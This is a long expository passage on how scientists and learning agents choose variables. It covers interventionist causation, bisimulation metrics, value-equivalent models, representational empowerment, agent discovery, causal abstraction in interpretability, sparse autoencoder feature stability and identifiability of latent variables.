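Grouping together everything that has the same effect may also make variables too coarse. A smoker and someone with high LDL might have the same risk of heart disease, but a variable that grouped them together would do little to explain why either was at risk. Franklin-Hall (2016) argues more broadly, in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist’s ‘Variables Problem’*, that Woodward's account lacks effective constraints on variables, so it either can't justify preferring high-level explanations to low-level ones or systematically favors explanations that are too high-level.

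*The Problem of Logically Complex Causes* finds another difficulty, which is that variables defined by "or" cause trouble for Woodward's definition of an intervention. It argues that interventionists could benefit from considering causal powers, the capacities that things have to produce effects. They would then be relying on some of the world's own structure, which the interventionist approach had seemed not to need.

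### Choosing from the measurements available

Rice objects that Woodward's criteria help only those who want causal explanations, whereas almost every scientist must build models with limited data, techniques and computing power. He calls this the "tyranny of availability" and argues that such limits can justify a choice of variables whatever the model's purpose.

His main example is a model by Garlick and colleagues (2011) of how chronic wasting disease spreads among mule deer. Deer move slowly through land that provides what they need and quickly through land that doesn't. A single average for the whole region would miss this, but modelling every detail would take too much computation. The researchers therefore adapted an averaging technique that had worked on similar problems. They divided the land into blocks of 30 by 30 kilometres because the available measurements were at that scale.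 The detailed model took 45 hours to simulate a year, while the averaged one took 3.85 seconds and gave similar results.

Nobody had to show that deer populations naturally divide into 30-kilometre blocks. Rice concludes that we should be cautious about calling the variables in a successful model natural, or even the best. Usually we can say only that they are the best of the variables scientists could have used to build a workable model.

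Availability is a good reason to use a variable, but a weak reason to trust what it seems to show about causes. Spirtes recalls that the original way of measuring cholesterol gave only the total, so availability favoured total cholesterol, which turned out to be an ambiguous variable. Rice's position can accommodate this, because he allows other reasons to override availability sometimes. But doctors could not have replaced the total with LDL and HDL until someone found a way to measure them separately.

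## The view that the agent's goals fix the variables

On the fourth view, a distinction between variables is worth drawing if it changes what the agent can achieve. For example, a patient who wants to avoid heart disease has good reason to distinguish LDL from HDL. If the patient cared only about a disease that depended on their sum, the sum would be enough.

This view has its most exact form in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards. The usual setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of states, actions and, for each action in each state, a reward and the probabilities of the possible next states. A reward k steps away has weight γᵏ, where γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The value of a state is the largest total weighted reward that the agent can expect to collect starting from it.

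### Bisimulation

A state abstraction is a rule that treats several states as one. One strict rule is bisimulation. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probability to each group of bisimilar states. According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), Milner and Park introduced the idea around 1980 for systems without probabilities, and Larsen and Skou extended it to probabilistic ones.

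Suppose the robot arm's actions are hand movements, its reward depends only on hand position, and there are no obstacles. The high-elbow and low-elbow postures with the same hand position are then bisimilar, and the agent loses nothing by ignoring the elbow. If someone puts a post at (0, 0.8) and penalises collisions, the two postures are no longer bisimilar.

Exact equality makes the rule fragile. As Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, point out, the probabilities usually come from estimates, and a tiny change in an estimate can separate two states that were bisimilar. They replace the yes-or-no rule with a distance. With one natural choice of weights, the distance between states x and y is

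d(x, y) = the maximum, over actions a, of (1 − γ)·|r(x, a) − r(y, a)| + γ·W(x, y, a)

where r is the reward and W compares the probabilities of the next states. To calculate W, think of the probabilities after x as a pile of sand that someone has to reshape into the probabilities after y. Moving one unit of sand between two states costs the distance d between them, and W is the cost of the cheapest way to do the whole job.

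For example, take four states, s, t, u and v, with a single action and γ = 0.9. States u and v each lead back to themselves forever. State v pays 1 at every step, and the others pay nothing. From s the agent moves to v with probability 0.5, from t it moves to v with probability 0.6, and otherwise it moves to u. For u and v, the formula gives

d(u, v) = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × d(u, v)

so d(u, v) = 1. To turn the probabilities after s into those after t, one has to move 0.1 of the sand from u to v, at a cost of 0.1, so d(s, t) = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The same steps give the other distances:

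| Pair | Distance | Difference in value |
|---|---|---|
| s and t | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| s and u | 0.45 | 4.5 |
| t and v | 0.46 | 4.6 |
| t and u | 0.54 | 5.4 |
| s and v | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| u and v | 1 | 10 |

No two of these states are bisimilar, but s and t are close. If an agent merged them and averaged their probabilities, it would give both a value of 4.95, but their true values are 4.5 and 5.4. If the probabilities were 0.5 and 0.501, the distance between s and t would be only 0.0009.

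Ferns and colleagues proved that the bisimulation distance between two states is at least 1 − γ times the difference in their values, so it is safe to merge states that are close enough. However, the distance can be larger than this bound. A state that gives a reward of 0.9 immediately and a state that gives a reward of 1 a step later have the same value when γ is 0.9, but they are not bisimilar. Bisimulation therefore keeps some distinctions that don't affect how much the agent can achieve.

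### Why the definition is not empty

Exactly one distance satisfies the formula, even though the distance appears on both sides of it. Suppose two distances satisfy it, and let δ be the largest disagreement between them on any pair of states. The right-hand side depends on the distance only through W, which is multiplied by γ, so after the formula is applied to both, they disagree by at most γδ. But applying the formula changes neither distance, so δ can be no larger than γδ. Because γ is less than 1, δ must be 0. *Metrics for Markov Decision Processes with Infinite State Spaces* (2012), by the same researchers, obtains this result from Banach's fixed-point theorem and extends it to continuous states.

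The argument also gives a way to compute the distance. Starting from a guess of 0 for every pair, repeated application gives d(u, v) = 0.1, 0.19, 0.271 and so on towards 1. Starting from 0.5 gives 0.55, 0.595 and so on, also towards 1. Because both guesses lead to the same value, a fixed point like this is a natural model of harmless circularity.

The yes-or-no version of bisimulation lacks this property. If v gave no reward, "all four states are equivalent" would satisfy the definition, but so would "no two states are equivalent", because with each state in its own group, the states would lead to different groups with different probabilities. Researchers choose between them by defining bisimulation as the largest relation that satisfies the condition. The distance requires no such choice, because it would be 0 for every pair.

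### Models that are right only about value

An agent that plans needs a model of what its actions will do. It usually learns this model by trying to predict the next state accurately. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argue that an agent with limited capacity should devote it to the predictions that planning will use.

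The definition of value equivalence uses the Bellman update, a basic step in calculating values. Given a policy and a function v that assigns a number to every state, the update gives each state its expected reward plus the discount factor γ times the expected v of the next state. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions if they produce the same updates for every policy and function in those sets.

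Value-equivalent models can make completely different predictions about what will happen. Suppose an action always leads to state B, and v assigns 0 to A, 5 to B and 10 to C. A model that predicts A or C with equal probability is wrong every time, but its expected v is also 5. If the agent later needs the expected value of a function that assigns 5 to B and 0 to A and C, the model will give 0 instead of 5.

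Adding policies and functions therefore rules out models. Grimm and colleagues prove that if the sets include every policy and every function, only a model that describes the environment perfectly can remain. In a finite environment with known rewards, one policy for each action and as many independent functions as there are states are enough to guarantee this. Theorems about agents that succeed at many tasks show a similar pattern.

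In experiments on a grid of four rooms, a catching game and balancing a pole on a cart, value-equivalent models led to better policies than models trained for accurate prediction. Their advantage was largest when the models had little capacity. This supports the goal-based view where resources are scarce. An agent with enough capacity to represent the whole environment would have less need to choose which variables to represent.

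MuZero, a program that learned to play Go, chess, shogi and Atari games at a very high level, works similarly. It converts an image of the board or screen into a hidden state, then predicts how hypothetical actions would change that state. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) says that the hidden state need not match the environment's true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the image. Training compares only the predicted reward, value and policy with their targets, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains. Grimm and colleagues read MuZero as an approximate case of value equivalence, though they admit this ignores many details.

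*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, 2023) found that MuZero's model evaluates unseen policies poorly, which limits how far planning can improve on the current policy. MuZero partly avoids this problem because its search favours actions that its policy already makes likely, and the model is more accurate about those. MuZero's variables therefore suit the goals and behaviour it had in training, and may suit new ones badly.

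Value equivalence also leaves the choice of coordinates open, because a hidden state and any reversible recoding of it can support the same predictions. An agent that calculates values from a fixed list of features only needs a model that is right about those features. Grimm and colleagues present this as a convenience, since the features settle which functions to use, but it also means that an earlier choice of variables determines what the model has to get right.

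### Utility and causal variables

*Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents* (Kinney and Watson, 2020) adds goals to the causal approach of Chalupka, Eberhardt and Perona, who group causes that have the same effects. In its invented example, a person who gets some pleasure from smoking but strongly prefers a long life is deciding whether to smoke, and what. The last column gives the person's expected utility for each choice.

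| Choice | Dies before 50 | Dies at 50–69 | Dies at 70–89 | Dies at 90 or later | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% | 1,772 |
| Other brand | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% | 1,729 |
| Nothing | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% | 1,947 |

The original method separates Marlboro from other brands because their probabilities differ slightly. It also treats dying before 50 and dying at 90 or later as a single outcome because each choice makes the two equally likely, though few people would accept that grouping.

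Kinney and Watson's method groups two outcomes only if the agent finds them equally good under every choice. It groups two choices if both give the highest expected utility or if neither does. Here the method groups the choices into "smoking" and "not smoking" and treats early and late deaths as separate outcomes.

But the rule for choices seems too coarse. If poison were a fourth option, the rule would group it with Marlboro as a choice that is not the best. If the best option then became unavailable, the agent would have no variable to distinguish a slightly worse choice from a disastrous one. The algorithm that Kinney and Watson run on data is less coarse, because it clusters choices by expected utility.

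They also reanalysed the Pacific wind and temperature data in which the original method had found El Niño. Their imagined agent strongly preferred sea temperatures near 26°C. The original method found four distinct wind patterns, but the new method found only one, an extreme version of the westerly wind associated with El Niño.

Kinney and Watson consider the complaint that this trivialises discovery because the algorithm just repeats what somebody told it to care about. They answer that discovery is always directed at some goal. Their own reanalysis suggests a better answer. The agent's preferences determined which differences in temperature mattered, but they were indifferent to wind, so the link between one wind pattern and bad outcomes came from the data.

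### When a representation only has to predict itself

Rewards come from outside the agent's representation. Many researchers would like to train networks without them, by having a network predict its own representation of the next moment or of a hidden part of an image. These joint-embedding predictive models don't have to predict every pixel, so they can ignore details such as the exact pattern of leaves on a tree. But they can also collapse, which means that the network represents every input in the same way, so its predictions are always right but its representation is useless.

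The smallest example has one input, x, with variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8 between one moment and the next. The network represents x as wx, and predicts its next representation by multiplying the current one by p. The mean squared error is

w²(p² − 1.6p + 1)

The best p is 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.36w². Gradient descent can always reduce this error by shrinking w, so w goes to 0 and the representation collapses.

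One remedy is to treat the target as a constant when calculating each update, so that the network cannot reduce its error by changing the target. In the small example, w² − p² then stays constant during training, as a² − b² did in the network with two weights. If w starts at 0.5 and p at 0.1, p rises to 0.8 and w to about 0.94, so the representation does not collapse. The error also rises, from 0.21 to 0.32, so this procedure does not simply minimise the error. The remedy can also fail. If w starts at 0.5 and p at 1.2, w still shrinks to 0.

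Other remedies change the training objective. Contrastive methods push the representations of different inputs apart. LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and Yann LeCun introduced in 2025, pushes the distribution of representations towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped cloud with the same spread in every direction. A constant representation has no spread, so the method penalises it. Balestriero and LeCun argue that this shape minimises the expected error on later tasks, and their method does not need to hold the target constant. LeWorldModel, a 2026 successor, uses the same penalty to train a predictive model directly from pixels.

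These methods prevent collapse, but they do less to determine the choice of variables. An isotropic Gaussian distribution is unchanged by rotation, so the penalty gives no reason to prefer one set of axes to another. A representation can also be spread out without keeping the information a particular agent will need.

Rewards prevent the same problem in bisimulation. Without the reward term, the only distance that satisfies the formula is 0 for every pair of states, which makes the representation constant. In an environment that never gives a reward, a constant representation is also right on the goal-based view, because no distinction between states would help the agent achieve more. But an agent that expects to acquire goals later would have reason to reject such a representation.

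### Representational empowerment

What should an agent represent if it does not yet know its future goals? Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, propose that it should favour representations that widen the range of goals it can plan for. They adapt an older measure called empowerment, which captures how much control an agent's actions give it over its future state. Representational empowerment replaces actions with edits to the agent's own representation, such as adding a variable or removing one:

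RepEmp(z) = the maximum, over ways of choosing U, of I(U; Z_T | Z₀ = z)

Here z is the current representation, U is a sequence of T edits, and Z_T is the representation that results. I measures, in bits, how much the choice of edits reveals about the result. If four possible edits reliably lead to four different representations, the score is 2 bits.

By itself, this would reward pointless variety, since four ways of renaming a variable would also score 2 bits. Dai and colleagues therefore compare representations by which goals the agent achieves when it plans with them. If the agent can achieve the same goals after any of the four edits, the score falls to 0.

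In a test of the idea, 70 people played an alchemy game in which changing one flask's properties could affect other flasks. At each step, participants chose whether to see properties on a scale with two, four or eight levels. Finer scales distinguished more values but were noisier. Participants chose the medium scale 43% of the time, the fine one 38% and the coarse one 19%. The medium scale's share rose from 35% in the first task to 46% in the last. Representational empowerment also favoured the medium scale here, and it predicted participants' choices better than the other criteria in the main comparison.

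The human evidence is limited. The experimenters supplied the three scales, so nobody had to invent a variable. People who used the medium scale more achieved more goals, but the correlation was only 0.24 and doesn't show that the scale caused the success. The same person did not reliably do better on tasks where they used the medium scale more. To score the choices, the researchers also had to reconstruct what each participant believed. Across 12 ways of doing this, representational empowerment was the best predictor more often than any rival, but its typical improvement over a model of people's habits was close to zero.

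In simulations, the researchers could assign the criteria directly, so the results support a causal conclusion about the simulated agents. They measured how well each agent recovered the causal graph using F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missing and spurious arrows. On new tasks, agents that used representational empowerment to choose the scale and ordinary empowerment to choose interventions scored 0.703. Choosing the scale by expected information gain lowered the score to 0.425, and choosing it at random lowered it to 0.376. Choosing interventions at random lowered it less, to 0.507.

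These results came from a setting in which the medium scale was best. When Dai and colleagues adjusted the noise so that the coarse scale was best for recovering the graph, agents guided by representational empowerment still chose the fine scale 91% of the time and scored 0.139, while agents restricted to the coarse scale scored 0.520. The criterion measures the ability to reach goals, which evidently isn't always the same as learning the right causes.

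In a third set of tests, a language model replaced the fixed menu by proposing new symbols for planning in two kinds of grid world, such as "the agent is holding the key". The system kept the symbols that made enough new goals achievable. In new environments, it succeeded 47% of the time in one kind and 48% in the other, compared with 3% and 6% for a version that kept every reliable proposal. Selection made a large difference, but each condition had only three runs, and Dai and colleagues call the evidence preliminary.

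A new environment required the agent to put one object next to another, and then do the same with a second pair. Every method succeeded less than 15% of the time. The language model could propose a symbol for "next to", but the system judged its variables by practice goals that it could already generate. None of those goals involved a relation between two objects, so the system never adopted the symbol.

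### Goals also come in variables

The main objection to this view, which the missing symbol illustrates, is that people state goals in variables too, so a goal can justify a set of variables only by relying on an earlier set. Kinney and Watson's agent, for example, cared about temperature, which is already a variable. In the alchemy game, the score for each scale counted only goals that the scale could express. And if an agent wanted grue emeralds, the same methods would lead it to distinguish grue from bleen.

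The best reply is that an agent can have a goal without describing it. Its reward can be just a number, and the bisimulation distance depends only on those numbers and the probabilities of moving between states, so renaming the states doesn't change any distance. Suppose each state records an emerald's colour and the date it was first examined. "Green, first examined in 2031" and "bleen, first examined in 2031" are two names for the same state, so an agent rewarded for green emeralds groups the states the same way in either language. Measures of simplicity lack this advantage, because whether green or grue counts as simpler depends on the starting vocabulary.

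But the reply assumes that the agent already has the right rewards and probabilities. Until 2030, an agent rewarded for green emeralds and one rewarded for grue emeralds will receive the same rewards. To predict which emeralds will be rewarded in 2031, each agent has to generalise from those past rewards, and its inductive bias operates on the variables it already has. The reward can therefore make one set of variables right without giving the agent any way to tell which set that is, and Lewis's natural properties have the same weakness.

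The distance also needs a list of states to start from. If the agent's sensors don't record the date, there is no state for "green, first examined in 2031", and no reward can restore the missing distinction. Whoever chose the sensors had therefore already made part of the choice of variables. So had whoever built the device that delivers the reward, because that device has to detect something.

Despite the objection, goals can still serve as a stopping point for justification. Wanting the hand to be at the target doesn't require evidence in the way that claiming it is there does. An engineer who wants it there has a good reason to track the elbow when a post is in the way, whether or not elbow angles are among the world's natural properties.

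## The view that variables are relative to an observer's frame

We have to decide what the agent is before we can ask which variables suit its goals. When the robot arm reaches for a target, one observer may count the whole robot as the agent, another only the policy network, and a third only the engineer who built the robot. On the fifth view, a set of variables is right or wrong only relative to a frame. These observers use different frames, so they need not disagree about any fact.

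### Four commitments

Abel and colleagues defend this view for agency, the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal. They start from an established account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a commitment by the observer that the system itself doesn't determine.

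Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary between an agent and its environment with an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holding a stick. The stick can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing. In 2019, Nan Jiang pointed out a similar choice in learning systems: an observer could draw the boundary around an algorithm's random number generator and every layer of its network, or around only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite Jiang's result that important quantities, including the optimal policy, can change with the boundary.

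Suppose, for example, that the early layers of the robot arm's network reduce a camera image to the hand's position, and the last layers choose a movement. If the agent is the whole network, it observes the image, which shows the elbow, so the optimal policy keeps the upper arm clear of the post. If the agent is only the last layers, it observes only the hand's position, which leaves out which way the elbow bends. The optimal policy for this agent may sometimes hit the post because it has to work without that information.

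The source of an action is easy to identify in extreme cases. A bird starts its own wingbeats, while a wall falls because a wrecking ball hits it. To identify the source in general, an observer needs a causal model, and so has to choose the model's variables.

Goals are harder to identify, because every behaviour fits some goal. A reward of zero for every outcome fits any system, since it makes every behaviour optimal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C fits the goal of setting it to 20°C, and a rock fits the goal of rolling down a hill. Ruling out such goals as meaningless requires a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed asking how useful it is to understand the system as having goals.

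Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count as adaptation. A fixed policy gives different outputs for different inputs, so it adapts if any change in output is enough, but not if the rule that maps inputs to outputs must change.

Abel and colleagues offer these as philosophical arguments and leave a proof and a formal definition of a frame to later work. They also leave open how to choose a frame, but they draw one candidate principle from Dennett, that we should prefer the frame that gives the best predictions or explanations.

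### Finding agents by experiment

The point about causal variables comes from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which proposes a way to find agents by experiment. The paper defines agents roughly as systems that would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

In the main example, a mouse in the middle of three squares chooses to go left or right. Because of ice, it reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so going right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the ice changed so that the mouse reached its chosen square with probability only 0.25, going left would have the 0.7 chance instead. A mouse that had learned about the change would switch, so its choice counts as a decision. A rock that happens to be the right size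 to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe got wider.

A similar test separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting the cheese, the mouse would have no reason to respond to changes in the ice. Its position is therefore only a means to the cheese.

The method starts from a list of variables, and different lists give different answers. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with a designer's blueprint for a thermometer, the thermometer built from it, and whether its reading is correct:

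| Variables in the model | What the method labels a decision | What it labels a goal |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correctness | The blueprint | Correctness |
| Thermometer, correctness | The thermometer | Correctness |
| Blueprint, thermometer | The blueprint | The thermometer |

These answers don't contradict one another. In the first model, the designer would draw a different blueprint if people measured temperature on a different scale. Someone who leaves out the blueprint sees only that the thermometer would be different, and reasonably concludes that somebody chose it.

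The answer also depends on how much of a system's history the observer includes. If the heater began to cool the room, an existing thermostat would behave as before, so by this definition it isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the heater would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. For the same reason, Kenton and colleagues count the process that trains a policy as an agent, but generally not the frozen policy it produces.

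### Whether relative means arbitrary

Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the commitments in a frame arbitrary, which is a stronger claim than saying that agency is relative to them. Speed is also relative to a frame. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 has a speed of 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the track. Both figures are facts that an observer can get wrong, and adding or subtracting the train's speed converts one into the other.

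Which agents a system contains depends on the variables used to describe it. Kenton and colleagues describe a system in which a critic estimates how much reward each action will bring and an actor picks the action with the best estimate. With all the variables included, their method finds two agents, because the actor aims for a high estimate and the critic for an accurate one. With a coarser set of variables, it finds a single agent that pursues the reward. Both descriptions are accurate. But a diagram that includes the detailed variables and marks only the critic as an agent is wrong, and it would mislead a safety analyst into thinking that the system isn't trying to influence its reward. Once the observer has chosen the variables, experiments can show that the actor adapts too.

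Methods for converting between frames are less developed. Someone who has the full thermometer model can leave out the blueprint to work out what the second modeller will find, but the second modeller can't work out what the full model would show. Kenton and colleagues hope to develop a general theory of such omissions. There is no comparable rule for converting between a frame in which the rock has a goal and one in which it has none.

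Abel and colleagues show that more than one frame is possible and that the choice can change the answer. There may still be reasons to choose one frame over another, and their call for research into frame-selection principles would make little sense if there were none. The claim that the choice is arbitrary is easier to defend if "arbitrary" means only that the system under study doesn't determine the choice by itself.

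Like Woodward, Kenton and colleagues want variables that one can set clearly and independently of one another, and they add that the variables should matter to the question. These criteria narrow the choice, partly by taking into account what the observer wants to know. But they don't settle it, since both joint angles and absolute directions for the robot arm meet them.

### Mapping an algorithm onto a network

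An engineer also needs a frame to identify the algorithm a trained network uses. Here the frame is a rule that maps patterns of activity to the algorithm's variables. Causal abstraction tests such a rule by checking that matching interventions on the network and the algorithm have matching effects, which applies the earlier consistency condition for coarse variables to networks.

Suppose a network sees two pairs of symbols and has to answer "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. One algorithm first checks each pair, recording the results as B₁ and B₂, and then compares B₁ with B₂. Given AA and BC, only the first pair matches, and given DE and FF, only the second does, so the algorithm answers "no" both times. If we run it on AA and BC but replace B₁ with its value from DE and FF, neither pair counts as matching, so it answers "yes". An engineer can make the same swap in the network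 by transplanting the activity thought to correspond to B₁ from one run to the other. If the network also answers "yes", that is evidence that the activity does correspond to B₁. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

Networks seldom keep each variable in its own neurons, so engineers usually describe a layer's activity in new coordinates before looking for the variables. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) recount an earlier study of a network trained on this task. No sets of neurons matched the algorithm, but rotating the layer's coordinates revealed a match.

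If engineers may rotate the coordinates, why not stretch and fold them as well? Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no restriction on the mapping except that it be reversible within each layer, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. The proof assumes that:

- The possible inputs form a countable set, as strings of text do.
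- Different inputs always produce different activity in every layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activity leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the second assumption lets a sufficiently flexible mapping identify the input from the activity and look up the value each of the algorithm's variables would have. The third guarantees that every output a swap requires has a pattern of activity that produces it. The mapping itself can therefore carry out the algorithm that the engineer meant to find in the network. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the assumptions about activity and outputs can fail, but they give reasons to think both are close to true in practice.

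Their experiments went beyond the theorem by using networks that could not do the task. In one test, language models read a sentence about two people and had to say which of them received something from the other. The algorithm's only internal variable recorded the order of the names. With flexible mappings, the algorithm aligned perfectly with untrained models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. With linear mappings, which include rotations, the largest model's alignment improved during training and roughly followed its accuracy on the task.

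On the task with two pairs, flexible mappings reached over 80% accuracy in an untrained network. Linear mappings had shown a difference between layers that disappeared with flexible mappings, so an engineer's conclusion about where the network keeps a variable could depend on the kind of mapping. But flexible mappings stayed near 50% for an algorithm that only copies the first symbol into a variable. Sutter and colleagues suspect that the mapping network was too small. A perfect mapping may exist but be hard to learn.

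An engineer who uses only linear mappings can miss variables that a network encodes nonlinearly, but one who allows any mapping can find an algorithm that isn't there in any useful sense. Sutter and colleagues found the linear results more convincing, but admitted that they could not formally justify that preference.

### Implementation and explanation

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem but deny that it makes causal abstraction useless. In their view, a network implements an algorithm whenever some mapping of this kind exists, because one could, at least in principle, use the mapping to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But an implementation need not be a good explanation.

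They compare two circuits for the task with two pairs. The first computes B₁ and B₂ and compares them. The second computes B₁ and computes the final answer D directly from all four symbols. It never computes B₂, but an observer can recover it, because B₂ is 1 exactly when B₁ and D are equal. Setting B₁ to 0 in the second circuit without changing B₂ requires fixing B₁ and also rewiring D so that it is 1 exactly when the second pair differs. Replacing B₂ with D is the same kind of redescription as replacing B with V in the example of two causal graphs, and it is closely related to replacing green with grue.

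Many people would feel that the second circuit doesn't really use the first circuit's algorithm. Geiger and colleagues attribute this feeling to what people want from an explanation. Engineers usually want to predict what a system will do with new inputs or after more training, rather than just describe a fixed list of inputs and outputs. A child who compares pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by checking each pair and then comparing the results should also be able to do this with arrows in place of the faces, provided she can tell up from down. A mapping that relies on patterns unrelated to how the system works gives little reason to expect this kind of generalization.

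Some evidence supports this distinction. When Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, its accuracy was low. Geiger and colleagues cite a study in which variables found with linear mappings helped predict how models would handle variants of a task, such as the same price comparison in a different currency.

On this reply, the choice of variables is still relative to an observer but much less arbitrary. Geiger and colleagues expect the right restrictions on mappings to differ between systems, tasks and explanatory aims, so the observer's interests still help determine the frame. But they don't determine whether the resulting predictions come true. The reply leaves open which new inputs should count as the same task, and an observer who had always grouped emeralds by grue might answer that question differently.

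### Features that change with the random seed

Instead of proposing an algorithm and looking for its variables, an engineer can let a second network propose variables. A sparse autoencoder takes a layer's activity as input, converts it into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then reconstructs the activity from that list. If h is the activity, the reconstruction is

ĥ = z₁e₁ + z₂e₂ + … + b

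where each eᵢ is a learned direction, called a feature, zᵢ is how strongly that feature is active, and b is a constant. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, and the design or an added penalty keeps most of the z's at zero. Features often have recognisable meanings, such as percent signs or adverbs of frequency.

Many researchers hoped that these features would be the network's own variables. If so, retraining the autoencoder from a different random seed should find them again. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by pairing the features of separately trained autoencoders. They counted a pair as shared if the two features' reading directions and writing directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means identical. Only 30% of features were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features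 trained on part of the language model Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% between autoencoders with about 32,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even after nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of an autoencoder's features appeared in no other run.

Some of the missing features were easy to interpret, so a clear meaning doesn't guarantee that a feature will reappear. The overlap also depended on the engineer's choices. It fell as the number of features rose, and was higher with longer training and with an older method of keeping the z's small. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a set of features is a useful way to divide up the activity, rather than a complete list of what the model truly uses.

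Another test, known as stitching, moves features between autoencoders of different sizes. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leask and colleagues (2025) found features that varied with the autoencoder's size and could be merged across sizes. A further test trains a second autoencoder, called a meta-autoencoder, on the features of the first. Paulo and Belrose note that the meta-autoencoder can split those features into more specific ones, which counts against treating the original features as indivisible.

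In June 2026, Gerasimov and colleagues reported more encouraging results from a study of what happens to the features that don't reappear. They trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. The average is higher than Paulo and Belrose's figure, but the model and the autoencoders were smaller than in the Llama case, and only the writing directions had to match.

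Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features were more often about surface details. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 38.9% of them, compared with 11.3% of the stable ones.

The unstable features rarely reappeared individually, but together they occupied much the same subspace, or set of directions, in every run. For example, in three dimensions, one run might use the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another the directions (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. The highest cosine similarity between the two sets is 0.67, so no feature matches at the 0.7 threshold. Yet both sets span the same space, so each can describe any activity the other can, provided the coefficients may be negative, which an autoencoder normally forbids. Gerasimov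 and colleagues think that much of the instability is an ambiguity of this kind, and they reproduced it in artificial data whose true features they knew.

So the activity seems to determine more than the 30% figure suggests. But the shared subspace has an effective dimension of about 60% of the whole, so finding it again narrows the choice of variables only moderately. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an autoencoder mostly from stable features, pooled from several runs, without losing accuracy. When they trained such a set further, however, some of its features drifted toward less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction.

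All these runs also share a frame, the assumption that a layer's activity is a sum of directions with only a few active at once, so agreement across seeds can't test that assumption. Plausible descriptions of the features can't test it either. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a study in which autoencoders trained on language models with random weights still produced features that seemed to have meanings.

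## Can data single out one set of variables?

Sparse autoencoders may give different features on each run because their training is unreliable, or because several sets of features fit the activity equally well. Better training could fix only the first problem. To find out when several sets would fit equally well, statisticians ignore training and ask what someone could work out from unlimited data.

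*Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (Ni, 2026) gives the standard definition of identification. A feature of a model is identified if it is the same in every model that satisfies the assumptions and predicts the same distribution of observations.

For latent variables, researchers usually ask for a little less. As Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning*, the learned variables should match the true ones one for one, but they may come in a different order and on different scales. The new scale can even be curved, so a method that returned the cube of a joint angle would still have found the angle. A weaker standard only requires a method to recover a group of variables together. (The theorem about natural latents gives a guarantee of this weaker kind.)

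Ni points out that rescaling isn't always harmless. In the earlier example, A and B have variances 1 and 2 and covariance 1, and one causal model has A causing B while the other has B causing A. We can choose between the models by assuming that both variables have equal noise variances. If A causes B, the noise variances are 1 and 1, and if B causes A, they are 2 and ½, so the assumption favours A as the cause. If B is instead recorded in units twice as large, every value of B is halved. The noise variances are then 1 and ¼ if A causes B, and ½ and ½ if B causes A, so the same assumption favours B as the cause.

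### Rotation

Let Z₁ and Z₂ be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

U = (Z₁ + Z₂)/√2

V = (Z₂ − Z₁)/√2

U and V also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for jointly normal variables means they are independent. So U and V together have the same distribution as Z₁ and Z₂. If some function turns Z₁ and Z₂ into camera images, another function can rotate U and V back to Z₁ and Z₂ and then produce the same images. Someone who sees only the images can't tell which pair produced them, however many images there are. The same is true for every other angle of rotation.

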